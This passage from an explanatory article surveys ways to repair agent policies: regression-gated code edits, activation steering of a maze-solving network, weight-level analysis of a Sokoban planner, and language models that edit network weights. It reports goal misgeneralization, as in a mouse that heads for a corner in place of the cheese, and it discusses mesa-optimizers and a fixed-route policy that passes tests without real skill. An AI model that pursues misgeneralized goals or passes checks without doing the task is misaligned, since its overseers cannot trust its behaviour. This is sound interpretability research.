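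Choi and colleagues explain that small edits also can't always repair a program's logic. HuGo gives the model three attempts to improve each version of the code, and accepts an edit only if the new version succeeds from more of 100 starting positions. After three failed attempts in a row, it stops and returns the best version so far. Small edits seldom replace one strategy with another. In a box-pushing task, for example, some programs push along the line from the robot through the box to the target. Others line up with one face of the box and switch faces whenever it drifts, which rarely gets the box there in time.

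HuGo therefore starts again several times and keeps the best program. Across its tasks, a single program averaged 43.9 percent success after refinement, while the best of ten averaged 79.1 percent. Ten programs cost about $11 in model fees. At that price, starting again can make more sense than continuing to patch a program built on a poor strategy.

### Keeping the rest working

A regression gate is a rule that accepts an edit only if the new version passes certain tests. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Kintsugi*, give an exact version for policies stored as a collection of rules and definitions. Let $K$ be the old collection and $K'$ the edited one. The gate requires

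$$M_{\text{protect}}(K') \ge M_{\text{protect}}(K) \quad \text{and} \quad M_{\text{focus}}(K') > M_{\text{focus}}(K)$$

$M_{\text{focus}}$ measures success on the kind of case the edit should fix, and $M_{\text{protect}}$ measures success on cases that must keep working. The gate also accepts an edit that leaves $M_{\text{focus}}$ unchanged but improves a measure chosen in advance, such as the number of invalid actions.

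In one example, a household agent carries an object to a closed cabinet and keeps trying to put it inside. The edit adds a rule to open the cabinet first. The gate accepts the edit only if the agent does better with closed cabinets and no worse with open cabinets, with surfaces that do not open, or at fetching objects. If $M_{\text{protect}}$ averages over these last three cases, however, an edit could break one of them, fix another and still pass.

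In *Toward Agentic Robotics* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), language models revised control code for simulated robots over several rounds of practice. A gate accepted a revision if it succeeded in more practice episodes than before and caused no more than two previously successful episodes to fail. On RoboDojo, a set of 42 robot tasks, the initial code succeeded in 30.9 percent of test episodes. Revisions raised this to 34.9 percent with the gate, but lowered it to 29.1 percent when the researchers kept every revision.

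Success was lower under a stricter gate, which accepted only revisions that broke nothing. After eight rounds, it was 72.1 percent on RoboTwin's two-armed tasks, compared with 81.7 percent under the usual gate. On ManiSkill3, another set of tasks, the figures were 72.0 and 75.4 percent. A strict gate blocks any edit that fixes five episodes and breaks one. It would also have rejected the first edit to the invented DoorKey agent, even though that edit was half of the correct repair. The usual gate can also reject good ideas, so if a rejected revision solves a new episode, the model is asked in the next round to combine that fix with the current code.

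Accepting repairs that break some other behaviour makes sense when every episode counts equally, but it would be a poor rule for behaviour that must never fail, which needs its own protected tests.

Untested changes made while the robot is running can also do harm, especially when they replace repairs that have already passed a test. Lai and colleagues let a model replace the code in the middle of an episode when the robot appeared to be stuck. On tasks where earlier repairs had passed a test and improved the code, the replacements rescued 9 episodes and broke 45. On tasks where no repair had passed, they rescued 19 and broke 7.

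Further rounds of gated repair brought little improvement. Average success was 76.4 percent after 8 rounds, 77.6 after 16 and 77.1 after 32.

### Coupling complexity

Weng suggests that programs become harder to repair as patches accumulate because their "coupling complexity" grows. *Learning Beyond Gradients* uses this term for the number of interdependent states, rules, tests, feedback signals and past constraints that an editor has to consider at once. Each coding agent can handle only a limited amount of it.

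Whether a repair breaks other behaviour depends more on how the lines of a policy affect each other than on how many there are. Weng contrasts a 500-line policy made of separate, well-tested parts with an 80-line policy in which every line affects every other. Suppose the longer policy has 25 parts of 20 lines each. Someone changing a line then has to consider the 19 others in that part and whatever the part passes to the rest of the program. In the shorter policy, they have to consider all 79 other lines. Rules 1 and 3 of the DoorKey agent were coupled in this way.

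Tests and replays reduce the load because the editor can run the program instead of working out every consequence in advance. Clear boundaries between parts and an easy way to undo changes also help. A more capable model with better notes and tools can manage more coupling. These are Weng's working hypotheses, and the post gives no way to calculate coupling complexity or to predict when a program will exceed an agent's limit.

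Weng advises maintainers to compress a program as well as add to it, by replacing accumulated patches with simpler rules that do the same job. The repaired DoorKey agent is a small example. Its fourth rule can never apply, so someone can delete it. The third rule can then lose its condition, because an open door has already triggered rule 2:

```
1. if not has_key and door == locked:    go to the key and pick it up
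2. if door == open:                      go to the green square
3. otherwise:                            go to the door and toggle it
```

This version behaves exactly like the four-rule one, but the next editor has less to consider. Compressing the rules is also an edit and needs the same regression tests, because a rule that looks redundant may handle a rare case.

Expert systems, programs that encode specialists' knowledge as rules, show how much work this can take. Around 1980, Digital Equipment Corporation began using one called XCON to configure customers' computer orders. XCON grew from several hundred rules to several thousand, and its maintainers had to revise many of them every year to handle new products. Digital eventually rebuilt it around a method that made the purpose of each group of rules explicit, which is compression on a large scale. XCON remained useful for years, so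 people could maintain a large rule system if it was valuable enough to justify paying a dedicated team. Coding agents may reduce that cost, but experiments with at most 32 rounds of revision are too short to show how a program holds up after years of patches.

### When the task needs another kind of program

One of Weng's unattended Codex runs scored 400 points in Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game poorly suited to if-else rules. Its policy follows a fixed route of 86 macro-actions (short sequences of moves treated as a unit), which takes 1,769 steps and hardly responds to what is on the screen. The route works because the game starts from the same random seed each time and the emulator's option to repeat actions at random is off. A regression test under those conditions would pass every time without showing that the policy can play the game.

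A person can read the whole route, but a local patch is unlikely to make it adaptable. If an editor adds a rule to jump whenever an enemy comes close, the extra jump delays every later move, so the character may mistime the next one and fall. The policy would also need to track where the character is on the route and bring it back when it strays. Weng suggests programs that combine macro-actions, search for a route, return to earlier states and keep a long-term memory.

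Code that responds to its surroundings also did better in the robot experiments. Lai and colleagues tested code on 16 tasks that require memory, before any rounds of repair. Fixed plans based only on the first camera image succeeded in 26.8 percent of episodes, while code that kept checking the camera and the robot's state succeeded in 41.3 percent.

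## Redirecting a maze-solving network by changing its activations

All the edits so far changed the text of a program, but most trained agents are networks, which have no text to change. In 2023, Mini and colleagues edited the 3.5-million-parameter maze network mentioned earlier by changing its activations, but not its weights, while it ran.

### A mouse with more than one goal

Langosco and colleagues trained the network with PPO to steer a mouse through random mazes to a piece of cheese. It has 15 convolutional layers, which process an image in small overlapping patches. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and either moves the mouse one square or leaves it in place. It has no memory of earlier steps. The mouse always starts at the bottom left, and in all 100,000 training mazes the cheese was somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right.

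When the cheese is outside the training region, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead, which is a case of goal misgeneralization. Because the mazes have no loops, the paths to the cheese and to the corner often separate at a single fork. In 5,239 runs with such a fork and the cheese outside the training region, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time.

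At the fork, the mouse is more likely to go for cheese that is close to the corner, a few steps from the fork, or close to the fork in a straight line. A statistical model using only these three distances predicted the mouse's choice correctly in 82.4 percent of cases. It is odd that straight-line distance matters, because a wall may lie in between and only the number of steps should matter to a mouse trying to reach the cheese quickly.

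The training set-up probably explains the mixture. Heading for the corner brought the mouse near the cheese, but the mouse still had to find the right square in the last few steps, so training rewarded both habits. Langosco and colleagues also trained networks with the cheese always in the corner square or in the 2 by 2 squares around it. Mini and colleagues found that those networks did not pursue cheese far from the corner.

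### Finding the channels that track the cheese

About halfway through, the network has turned each picture into 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 numbers. Mini and colleagues built a maze editor that displayed these channels while they moved the cheese. In channel 55, a patch of positive values followed the cheese, and most other values stayed slightly negative. Ten other channels behaved similarly.

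A channel can follow the cheese without having any effect on the mouse, so the researchers tested the eleven channels by copying activations between mazes:

1. Run the network on a second maze and save the activations of the eleven channels.
2. Run it on the first maze, but overwrite those channels with the saved values.
3. Let the rest of the network finish its computation, and compare the action probabilities with the originals.

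If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. If the positions differ, the mouse should act as if the cheese had moved.

| What the swap changed | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a different or random place |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely action at the fork, eleven cheese channels | 11% of mazes | 40% of mazes |
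| Average action probability, eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Average action probability, eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The first row supports the hypothesis fairly well, but because 11 percent is not zero, the channels must carry something besides the cheese's position. The averages in the second row are less convincing because they cover every square of the maze, so a large change at one fork hardly affects them.

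### Setting one activation

The simplest edit sets a single number in channel 55, at the grid position (i, j) that corresponds to a chosen square of the maze:

$$A_{55,i,j} \leftarrow 5.5$$

The real cheese produces a value of about 0.6 there, so the edit creates a very strong false signal. The mouse often walks to the chosen square and ignores the real cheese, even though the edit changes only one of 32,768 activations. Sometimes it ignores the edit, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

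To measure success, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated how likely the mouse was to take the direct path to each square. A long path has a lower probability than a short one even if the mouse is equally reliable at each step. They therefore took the geometric mean over the t steps:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{k=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_k \mid s_k)\right)^{1/t}$$

Here $\pi(a_k \mid s_k)$ is the probability of the correct move at step k. In 13 by 13 mazes, the edit to channel 55 gave an average of 0.647 over all target squares. Setting one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0 gave 0.695.

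These scores make the edits look more reliable than they are. Suppose a path has nine steps that the mouse takes with probability 0.95 and one fork where it turns the right way with probability 0.05. The mouse then follows the whole path only about 3 percent of the time, but the path scores 0.71, higher than either average.

Retargeting also succeeds less often as the target gets farther from the path between the starting square and the top-right corner. The edited network was still more likely than the original to go to the target at every distance measured, but the original's probability was low far from that path. Nobody had run the statistics for the largest mazes, but in a comment on the post by Mini and colleagues, one of the researchers guessed that retargeting there would work about half the time for the top-left corner and 14 percent of the time for the bottom-right.

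### Subtracting a cheese vector

The second edit changes all 32,768 activations at once. Let $A(m, c, p)$ be the activations for maze $m$ with the cheese at $c$ and the mouse at $p$, and let $s$ be the starting square. The cheese vector is the difference between two runs of the network, one with the cheese in the picture and one without:

$$v_{\text{cheese}} = A(m, c, s) - A(m, \varnothing, s)$$

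The network then runs as usual, except that every step subtracts this vector:

$$A'(m, c, p) = A(m, c, p) - v_{\text{cheese}}$$

At the starting square, the terms cancel and leave exactly the activations of a maze without cheese. Once the mouse has moved, the cancellation is only approximate, but the edit still worked well. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Using random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's movements incoherent.

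Adding the vector had almost no effect. If it represented a desire for cheese, adding it should have made the mouse pursue the cheese more strongly. Mini and colleagues suggest that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one location from the network, while adding it only repeats information the network already has. In many mazes the edited mouse behaved just as if the cheese were missing, though in a few it did not. The vector also worked in a different maze if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, but usually failed when it was farther away.

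One reader of the original post similarly asked why the researchers called channel 55 part of the mouse's motivation when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that a motivation has to consist of such simple parts, and that changing where the mouse believes the cheese is counts as changing its goal. The reader answered that editing beliefs would not give reliable control over an agent that makes complicated plans. The researchers agreed that retargeting was not a practical way to control very capable systems, and said they were more interested in how goals form.

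### Adding a top-right vector

The third edit strengthens the pull of the corner. Many mazes have no open path to the extreme top right, and opening one makes the mouse more inclined to go that way. If $m'$ is the maze with such a path opened, the vector is

$$v_{\text{corner}} = A(m', s) - A(m, s)$$

and the edit adds it at every step. (The formula in the paper's main text has the two mazes the other way round, but the appendix describes this order, which also fits the results.) Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to turn towards the corner at the fork. Subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so. When Mini and colleagues subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector together, they got both effects, which surprised them because they had expected the two to interfere.

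Neither vector repairs the original fault. To make the mouse fetch cheese wherever it is, an editor would want to strengthen the mouse's attraction to the cheese or weaken its attraction to the corner, but those two edits had no effect. The edits that worked make the mouse seek the corner more than it already did.

### Why control is only partial

Duplication among the cheese channels makes the mouse harder to redirect. After an edit to channel 55, the other ten still mark the cheese's real location. The channels are not exact copies, since changing channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. Editing more channels worked better than making a larger change to one. Even editing all eleven worked less well than moving the real cheese to the target square, which suggests that mechanisms beyond these channels also guide the mouse.

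Redundancy may be greater in larger agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests on GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, as it chose moves on a grid. The researchers replaced its activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal had moved. Replacing them at every layer always changed the chosen move, but replacing them at only one of the three layers tested separately did not.

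The other obstacle is that the mouse has several goals, whose strength depends on the situation. Changing the apparent position of the cheese doesn't stop the mouse from being drawn to the corner, so it is hardest to redirect when the two goals pull it in different directions. The mouse also has goals besides these two, since in some mazes it settles at neither the cheese nor the corner.

An activation edit also has to be repeated at every step, because the network computes new activations each time. This makes it easy to undo, since the original policy returns as soon as the edits stop. By contrast, a change to a line of code, such as the repair to the Pong program, applies to every later game, and the next maintainer can read it. A constant vector could be built into the network permanently, but a cheese vector is correct for only a small area of the maze, so someone would need a new one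 whenever the cheese moved.

### What later studies found

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), a follow-up a few months later, came closer to a repair. It looks at the last convolutional layer of the same network, where some channels correspond to directions of movement. When the total activation in channel 73 is high, for example, the mouse tends to go right. The paper looked at cases where the mouse stood at a fork and this total was high. In mazes like those used in training, the cheese was to the right in 98 percent of these cases. When the cheese was outside the region where it was placed in training, it was to the right in only 33 percent of cases and the corner was to the right in 65 percent, but the mouse still went right in 98 percent.

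Channel 121 does the same for "go up". The experimenter set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is rarely useful. The mouse found the cheese in 52 percent of them, compared with 40 percent before. It found cheese it had previously missed in 15.7 percent of mazes and missed cheese it had previously found in 3.5 percent, so the edit had side effects even in this favourable test. A proper regression test would need mazes with the cheese above the mouse, where a missing "up" signal should do more harm. Setting 16 such channels to zero in one test maze did not change the mouse's choice of goal, which again suggests that the information is spread widely.

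In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) examined the network with different tools and confirmed that the mouse tends to head for the corner. With no cheese in the maze, the mouse moved up with a probability above 80 percent. In another maze, where the way to the corner led left, it moved left with a probability of 96 percent. They found no channel devoted to the cheese at an earlier layer. At the layer that contains channel 55, they grouped positions by their values across all 128 channels, but could not interpret the groups clearly. They did not repeat the edits, so this is not a failed replication, but it shows that someone using another method could miss the cheese channels.

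All of these activation edits were made on one trained network. The three distances that predict the mouse's choice had mostly similar effects in a dozen other networks from Langosco and colleagues, but nobody has reported trying the same edits on those networks. Training can also produce unexpected preferences. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a similar maze preferred a yellow gem to a red line. The study trained 100 agents with different random seeds to see how such preferences vary.

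The best evidence that the general approach carries over comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple classifiers to read from a network's activations which way the agent would later enter each square, or push a box off it. Each classifier contains a list of 32 numbers $w_k$ for each answer $k$, such as "left" or "never". To make the network represent that answer at square $(x, y)$, they added the list to the activations there:

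$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers built levels with a short and a long route, marked squares on the short one as "never", and added a direction at the start of the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 percent of cases when the routes were for the agent, and in 56 to 81 percent when they were for a box, depending on which of the three layers they edited. With random lists of similar size, success was between 4 and 34 percent. They repeated the "never" edits at every step, even though the network has memory.

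These edits were more reliable than the ones in the maze, perhaps because they changed the agent's planned route and not just the apparent position of an object. The comparison is rough, though, because these levels were handmade to offer two clear routes.

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, found a case where vectors made by subtraction fail. Their agent can reach its goal by an upper or a lower route. To make it prefer the upper one, a standard method subtracts the average activations of lower-route runs from those of upper-route runs. This edit changed the probability of taking the upper route from 0.43 to 0.41. At the fork, the agent sees the same thing whichever route it is about to take, so its activations there don't differ. The averages differ only because of squares the agent reaches after it has chosen. A cheese vector doesn't have this problem, because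 the two pictures whose activations are subtracted differ before the mouse chooses.

Their alternative gives each action credit for what followed it:

$$v = \mathbb{E}\left[\,(G_t - b(o_t))\,\nabla_h \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)\,\right]$$

$G_t$ is the reward after step $t$ under the new preference, and $b(o_t)$ is a baseline for that observation. The last factor is the direction that moves the activations $h$ to make the chosen action more probable. This direction differs between "up" and "down" even when the activations are the same. Adding the resulting vector raised the probability of the upper route to 0.82, close to the 0.86 from retraining the weights. A vector for the lower route raised that route's probability from 0.57 to 0.83.

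The method also works on larger game networks, though its side effects there are less certain. In simulated football, Poupart and colleagues raised one team's completed passes from 6 to about 30 per match. The team's average goal difference fell from 0.2 to −0.4, but results varied too much between matches to tell whether it had become worse.

In robots, an edit can also disturb basic control. *Latent Activation Editing* (2025) edits the activations of a network that flies several quadrotors, to help them avoid collisions. The edits had to preserve the activations that describe each robot's own motion, or the network could command movements that the robot cannot make. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) limits the change by using a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to translate the activations into separate features. A steering policy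 then adjusts a small set of those features at every step, while the original network's weights stay fixed.

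## Reading a planning algorithm from the weights of a Sokoban network

The researchers who edited the maze network knew which activations to change, but not how the network computed them or used them to choose a move. More is known about a network that plays Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle in which Bush and colleagues steered an agent onto a longer route. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of this network's planning method from its weights, then used what they had learned to edit the weights.

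### The puzzle and the network

A Sokoban player can push a box but not pull it, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level becomes unsolvable. A good player therefore works out a box's whole route before pushing it and checks that the route won't block another box.

The network is a DRC(3,3), short for Deep Repeating ConvLSTM. It has three recurrent layers of 32 channels each and runs all three layers three times before every move. Each channel has one activation per square of the board, and these carry over from one move to the next as the network's memory. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained the network by reinforcement learning for 2 billion steps on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a 10 by 10 board. They report that it has 1,285,125 parameters, about 0.8 million of them in the final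 layers, which turn the last recurrent layer's activations into a move.

The network behaves as if it plans, although it has no built-in simulator of the game or search procedure. It solves 76.6 percent of medium-difficulty levels, and 81.3 percent when it has to process the board for six steps before its first move. In normal play, the agent often walks in a circle before it touches a box. The forced wait removed about 75 percent of these early circles, which suggests that the agent circles to give the network more time to compute.

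### Planning a route on one small level

The level below is invented, but resembles one in the 2025 study. The player (`@`) has to push the box (`B`) around a block of walls (`#`) to the target (`T`). The box can go down then right, or right then down, and each route takes six pushes.

```
Level          Down, then right    Right, then down
#######        #######             #######
#@....#        #.....#             #.....#
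#.B...#        #.v...#             #.>>>v#
#..##.#        #.v##.#             #..##v#
#..##.#        #.v##.#             #..##v#
#....T#        #.>>>T#             #....T#
#######        #######             #######
```

The network stores each route in path channels, which represent future moves in particular directions. Each arrow in the diagram shows a strong activation in the channel for the arrow's direction. For example, a strong activation in a "box down" channel marks a square from which the network plans to push a box down.

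The network builds the routes with kernels, small grids of weights that compute a square's new activation from the square and its neighbours:

1. Kernels that read the picture mark the first squares of a path. They mark "down" and "right" at the box and just beyond it, and also on the squares that lead into the target.
2. Other kernels copy each mark to the next square in a straight line. Some extend a path forward from the box, and others extend it backward from the target. Each pass through a kernel moves the path by one square.
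3. Turning kernels pass a mark from one direction's channel to another's, so that a path going down can continue to the right. Their weights are smaller than those of the straight kernels, so a path usually turns only when it can't go straight on.
4. Walls, boxes and targets add negative values, which stop the path from running through them.
5. On the box's own square, "down" and "right" are now both active. Further kernels make each direction suppress the others on the same square, until only the strongest remains.

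In the level that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, the "down" channel had slightly larger weights, and only the "down" route was still active by the second step. When they set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

The network then copies the winning route into channels for the player's movements, shifted by one square because the player stands behind the box. Another group of channels picks out the direction marked on the player's current square, and the final layers read the move from those channels.

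Now suppose a wall blocks the middle of the top corridor. The path to the right runs into it, and the "right" channel becomes negative at the wall. The kernels that extend paths also spread negative values, so the negative value travels back towards the box and erases the path. The mark for "right" at the box then fades, leaving "down" as the stronger direction.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a 20 by 20 level by making the negative values near a wall positive. The network then planned a route through the wall. They repeated the change in cases from 512 levels where a path had faded next to a negative value. The change kept the path from fading in 85.1 percent of cases for channels that store distant moves, but in only 48.9 percent for channels that store imminent ones. The second figure may be lower partly because the competition between directions also produces negative values.

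The network has separate channels for imminent and distant moves because two boxes may need to cross the same square in different directions. It keeps the later move in a long-term channel, where the competition can't remove it, and transfers it to a short-term channel after the first box has passed. The short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and the long-term ones up to about 50.

Taufeeque and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, a standard method that searches for a route from both ends at once. The strength of a path's activations acts as its score, because it determines which path survives. Each square in the network holds its own piece of the plan, and the pieces can be temporarily inconsistent, whereas a textbook search program writes out a complete plan and gives it a single score.

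### Testing the labels

The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and classed 59 as path channels. To test whether the plan is stored in the path channels, they erased the memory of a group of channels at a single step. They replaced the group's stored activations with those the network would compute from the previous picture alone, starting from a blank memory. The channels could still do short calculations but lost everything carried over from earlier moves.

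Removing memory from the path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while removing it from the other 37 channels lowered the rate by 10.5 percent. Some of the difference could come from the larger number of path channels, so the researchers also removed memory from a random 37 of them, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3 percent. The plan is therefore mostly in the path channels, although the other channels also store something useful.

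In a second test, Taufeeque and colleagues checked the individual labels by editing channels at 10,000 moments of play to try to make the agent change its next move. The table shows how often this worked, alongside their 2024 results for probes, which are classifiers like those Bush and colleagues used.

| What the researchers edited | Number of channels | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Next move, spread over the whole board | 4 | 99.7% |
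| Next move, at the player's square | 4 | 98.9% |
| Box and agent paths together | 30 | 88.1% |
| Box paths | 20 | 86.3% |
| Agent paths | 10 | 53.2% |
| Activations chosen by a box probe | – | 82.5% |
| Activations chosen by an agent probe | – | 20.7% |

The scores for the next-move channels are the least surprising, because the final layers take the move almost directly from them. The score for box paths is better evidence about planning. Agent paths score lower partly because they affect the move only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moments when the player was pushing one.

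### What probes missed

Editing the channels directly worked better than using probes, but the advantage is clear only for agent paths, because the margins of error overlap for box paths. The probe results also come from hard levels, while the channel results probably come from medium ones. In the table, an edit counts as successful if any alternative direction worked. The average success rate across the three alternatives was 49.3 percent for the box probe and 7.1 percent for the agent probe.

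The two methods also led to different conclusions about the same network. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it held several plans at once or compared their values, and concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search. A year later, analysis of the channels and kernels found competing paths. The probes were designed to predict what the agent would eventually do, which gives only one answer per square, so they may have missed the competing paths.

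Researchers can use probes to correct a bad decision without fully understanding the mechanism behind it. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a box beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target blocks the corridor. Their agent, a separately trained DRC(3,3), solved none of these levels unless it had time to wait first.

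The researchers then added a direction from a probe to the activations at one square. The edit marked either the player's step into the corridor or a push that moved the near box out of the way. These edits let the agent solve levels without waiting, but success depended on the layer. In the second layer, marking the player's step worked well, but marking the push did no better than adding random numbers. The person making the edit has to know the right move for each level.

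### Scaling the weights for larger boards

Understanding how paths grow allowed a more general edit that doesn't require knowing a level's solution. It corrects a fault that appears on boards larger than those in training.

The original network can't play on larger boards because its final layers fit only a 10 by 10 grid. The recurrent layers have no such limit, since they apply the same kernels to every square. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues therefore replaced the final layers with a 135-parameter formula that computes the next move from the last recurrent layer. The formula chose the same move as the original layers 77.9 percent of the time on medium levels. With it, the network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both dimensions.

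However, the network failed on some long levels that need little planning. In zig-zag levels, for instance, the route just winds back and forth. The network solved these up to 15 by 15 but failed on every larger one, even with extra computation time.

This failure occurs because a path's activations weaken as the path gets longer, and they fade away before the path from the box meets the path from the target. If each extension kept 90 percent of the strength, for example, 35 percent would be left after 10 squares and 4 percent after 30. The network never had to extend paths so far on its training boards.

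Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the paths by multiplying a set of recurrent weights by 1.2. In the example, each extension would then keep 108 percent of the path's strength, so the path would no longer fade, and the network's bounded activations would stop it from growing forever. The edited network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25. It also solved the blocked-path test level at 40 by 40, while the original network could solve that level at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30.

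Raising the multiplier from 1.2 to 1.4 made the plan on the 40 by 40 level get stuck in a loop, and other activations changed chaotically from step to step. This is probably because the network finds good routes partly by letting bad ones fade, which is harder when every signal is stronger. On much larger boards, paths fade even with the edit.

The edit is also less precise than the explanation it is based on. It scales all the kernels through which the recurrent layers pass activations to themselves and to one another, about 221,000 weights, or 17 percent of the network. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels, which Taufeeque and colleagues had identified as responsible for the failure, did not work as well.

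The evidence for the repair comes from two kinds of handmade level. The appendix on the repair gives no solve rate for the edited network on ordinary 10 by 10 boards, so we can't tell whether the edit made the network worse at them. A test on the 484 larger levels would also show whether the edit helps with puzzles that are difficult as well as long.

### Making the network take the longer path

Another experiment changed which of two routes the network chose. It set the network's starting activations and left the weights unchanged. In the single level used, a box could reach its target by a path of 13 squares on the left or 7 on the right. The researchers wrote all but two squares of each path into the starting activations.

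Both paths reached the target at the same time. The network chose the longer one, which arrived with stronger activations because its final stretch was straight. When the researchers left three squares to complete on the longer path and two on the shorter, the network chose the shorter one.

So the network usually takes the shorter path without comparing lengths, because paths grow one square at a time and the shorter one normally connects first. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so shorter routes earn more reward, but the strength of a path's activations doesn't encode its length. This is a harmless example of a gap between what training rewards and what a network computes. It would be hard to notice from ordinary play, because the path that connects first is nearly always the shorter one.

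Taufeeque and colleagues also present the network as a real example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal search. They hope similar work on language-model agents could help people find and correct wrong goals. Their Sokoban edits don't test that hope directly, because neither changed the network's goal of getting the boxes onto the targets. One edit extended the search's reach, and the other affected which route the network chose.

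### What remains unexplained

No one has found a clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels. Taufeeque and colleagues describe them in one place as not very useful and in another as sometimes important, apparently on harder levels. They believe these channels influence moves only through the short-term path channels.

The other labels vary in how much they explain. The researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from 17 features, such as the positions of targets and the future moves of boxes. The average correlation was 0.66 for box paths but only 0.48 for the 29 path channels that combine several directions, not far above the 0.40 for channels with no label. They consider these figures lower bounds because their simple formula can't represent things like rejected routes.

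The kernels are also messier than the five steps above suggest. The clear pattern for extending a path appears when the researchers average many kernels, but most of the individual kernels that extend "box down" paths don't show it. The account also largely leaves out the cell state, one part of each layer's memory, although replacing it with its average lowered the solve rate by 21 percent.

The account also leaves some behaviour unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, and the account doesn't show how the network decides when to switch. Paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets within 10 to 15 squares, for unknown reasons. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape can also change the chosen plan, even when these changes shouldn't matter. Predictions of an edit's effect would be least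 certain in cases like these.

The detailed analysis covers only one trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues are fairly confident that other DRC(3,3) networks trained on Sokoban work the same way, and the agent Bush and colleagues trained separately also builds paths from both ends. A network with a different design could have learned another method.

### How much work the account took

The researchers tried several automated methods, including programs that search for important circuits, but these didn't work well on this network, so they had to inspect the channels themselves. At half a day per channel, one person would need about ten working weeks to label all 96. The recurrent layers also have 24,576 kernels connecting these channels. That is too many to study individually, so the researchers started with the kernels that had the largest effects.

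They then had to build special levels, design the edits and run the tests. The study has four authors and builds on their earlier work with probes, so a rough guess for the total is six months to two years of one person's time. At half a day per channel, a network with 10,000 channels would take one person about 20 years to label.

Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their work advances the "Pareto frontier" between the complexity of what a study explains and the completeness of the explanation. They mean that every comparable study they know of explains something simpler or gives a less complete explanation. Research on small networks that do arithmetic, for example, explains much simpler algorithms very thoroughly. Studies of language models examine far larger networks, but usually explain one simple behaviour or how the model handled one particular prompt.

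The claim is plausible, but it depends on how people measure complexity. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest counting the parts in a causal diagram of the algorithm, but they don't calculate this for their own network or the others. They also mention a possible exception, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose many separate explanations might combine into a larger diagram.

A stronger test of completeness would be to turn the explanation into a program and check whether it chooses the same moves as the network. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to code their explanation as an explicit diagram of this kind, but they list the attempt among the methods that did not work well. Unlike the short Pong program, which can run in place of the network it came from, their explanation can't yet be run to play the game.

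## Language models that read, repair and write the weights of small policies

Taufeeque and colleagues had to inspect their Sokoban network channel by channel before they could edit its weights. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT tried a much faster approach on other small networks. They showed a language model a network's weights as plain text, then asked it what the network does, how to repair it, or what weights a new network should have. They call this weight-space programming in their blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. The language model changes the network's weights directly, so there is no separate program to maintain, and the edit needs no gradient training.

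### What the model sees and what it may run

Kundu summarises the original experiments in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, then repeats them with another model. Each prompt lists the network's weights, one row per input unit. In Kundu's version, the model can answer with lines such as `W2[3,17] = 1.25`, which a script copies into the network.

The model in the original study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, worked on most of the game policies without tools, so it could not run the network, write code or test its answer. For the board game Go, it had a Python session for building the weights and could run the network only in a fixed number of batches of 128 games.

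Printed weights take up a lot of text. A network of 13,586 weights took about 36,000 tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes) in the most compact format Kundu used. At that rate, the maze network with 3.5 million parameters would need more than 9 million tokens.

The clearest repair in the original study was to a policy that controlled a simulated car in the physics game Kinetix. The policy, a network of 171,664 weights, drove the car into a ramp, where it stalled. Astra changed about 6,000 of the weights (3.5 percent) in a single reply, and the edited policy succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes.

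Astra also wrote policies from scratch for three games in MinAtar, a miniature version of Atari. It received the rules and source code but no examples of play. The table gives the scores that Takehi and colleagues reported.

| Game | Weights written by Astra | PPO, 100 million steps | PPO, 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 15.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 5.6 | 88.9 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 25.8 | 55.2 |

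The Breakout result looks more impressive than it should, because the PPO networks were probably weak. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites a tuned version of PPO that scored about 679 on the same game, though its set-up may have differed. Takehi and colleagues also ran most experiments only one to four times and did not state their grading rules.

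### One rule written as weights

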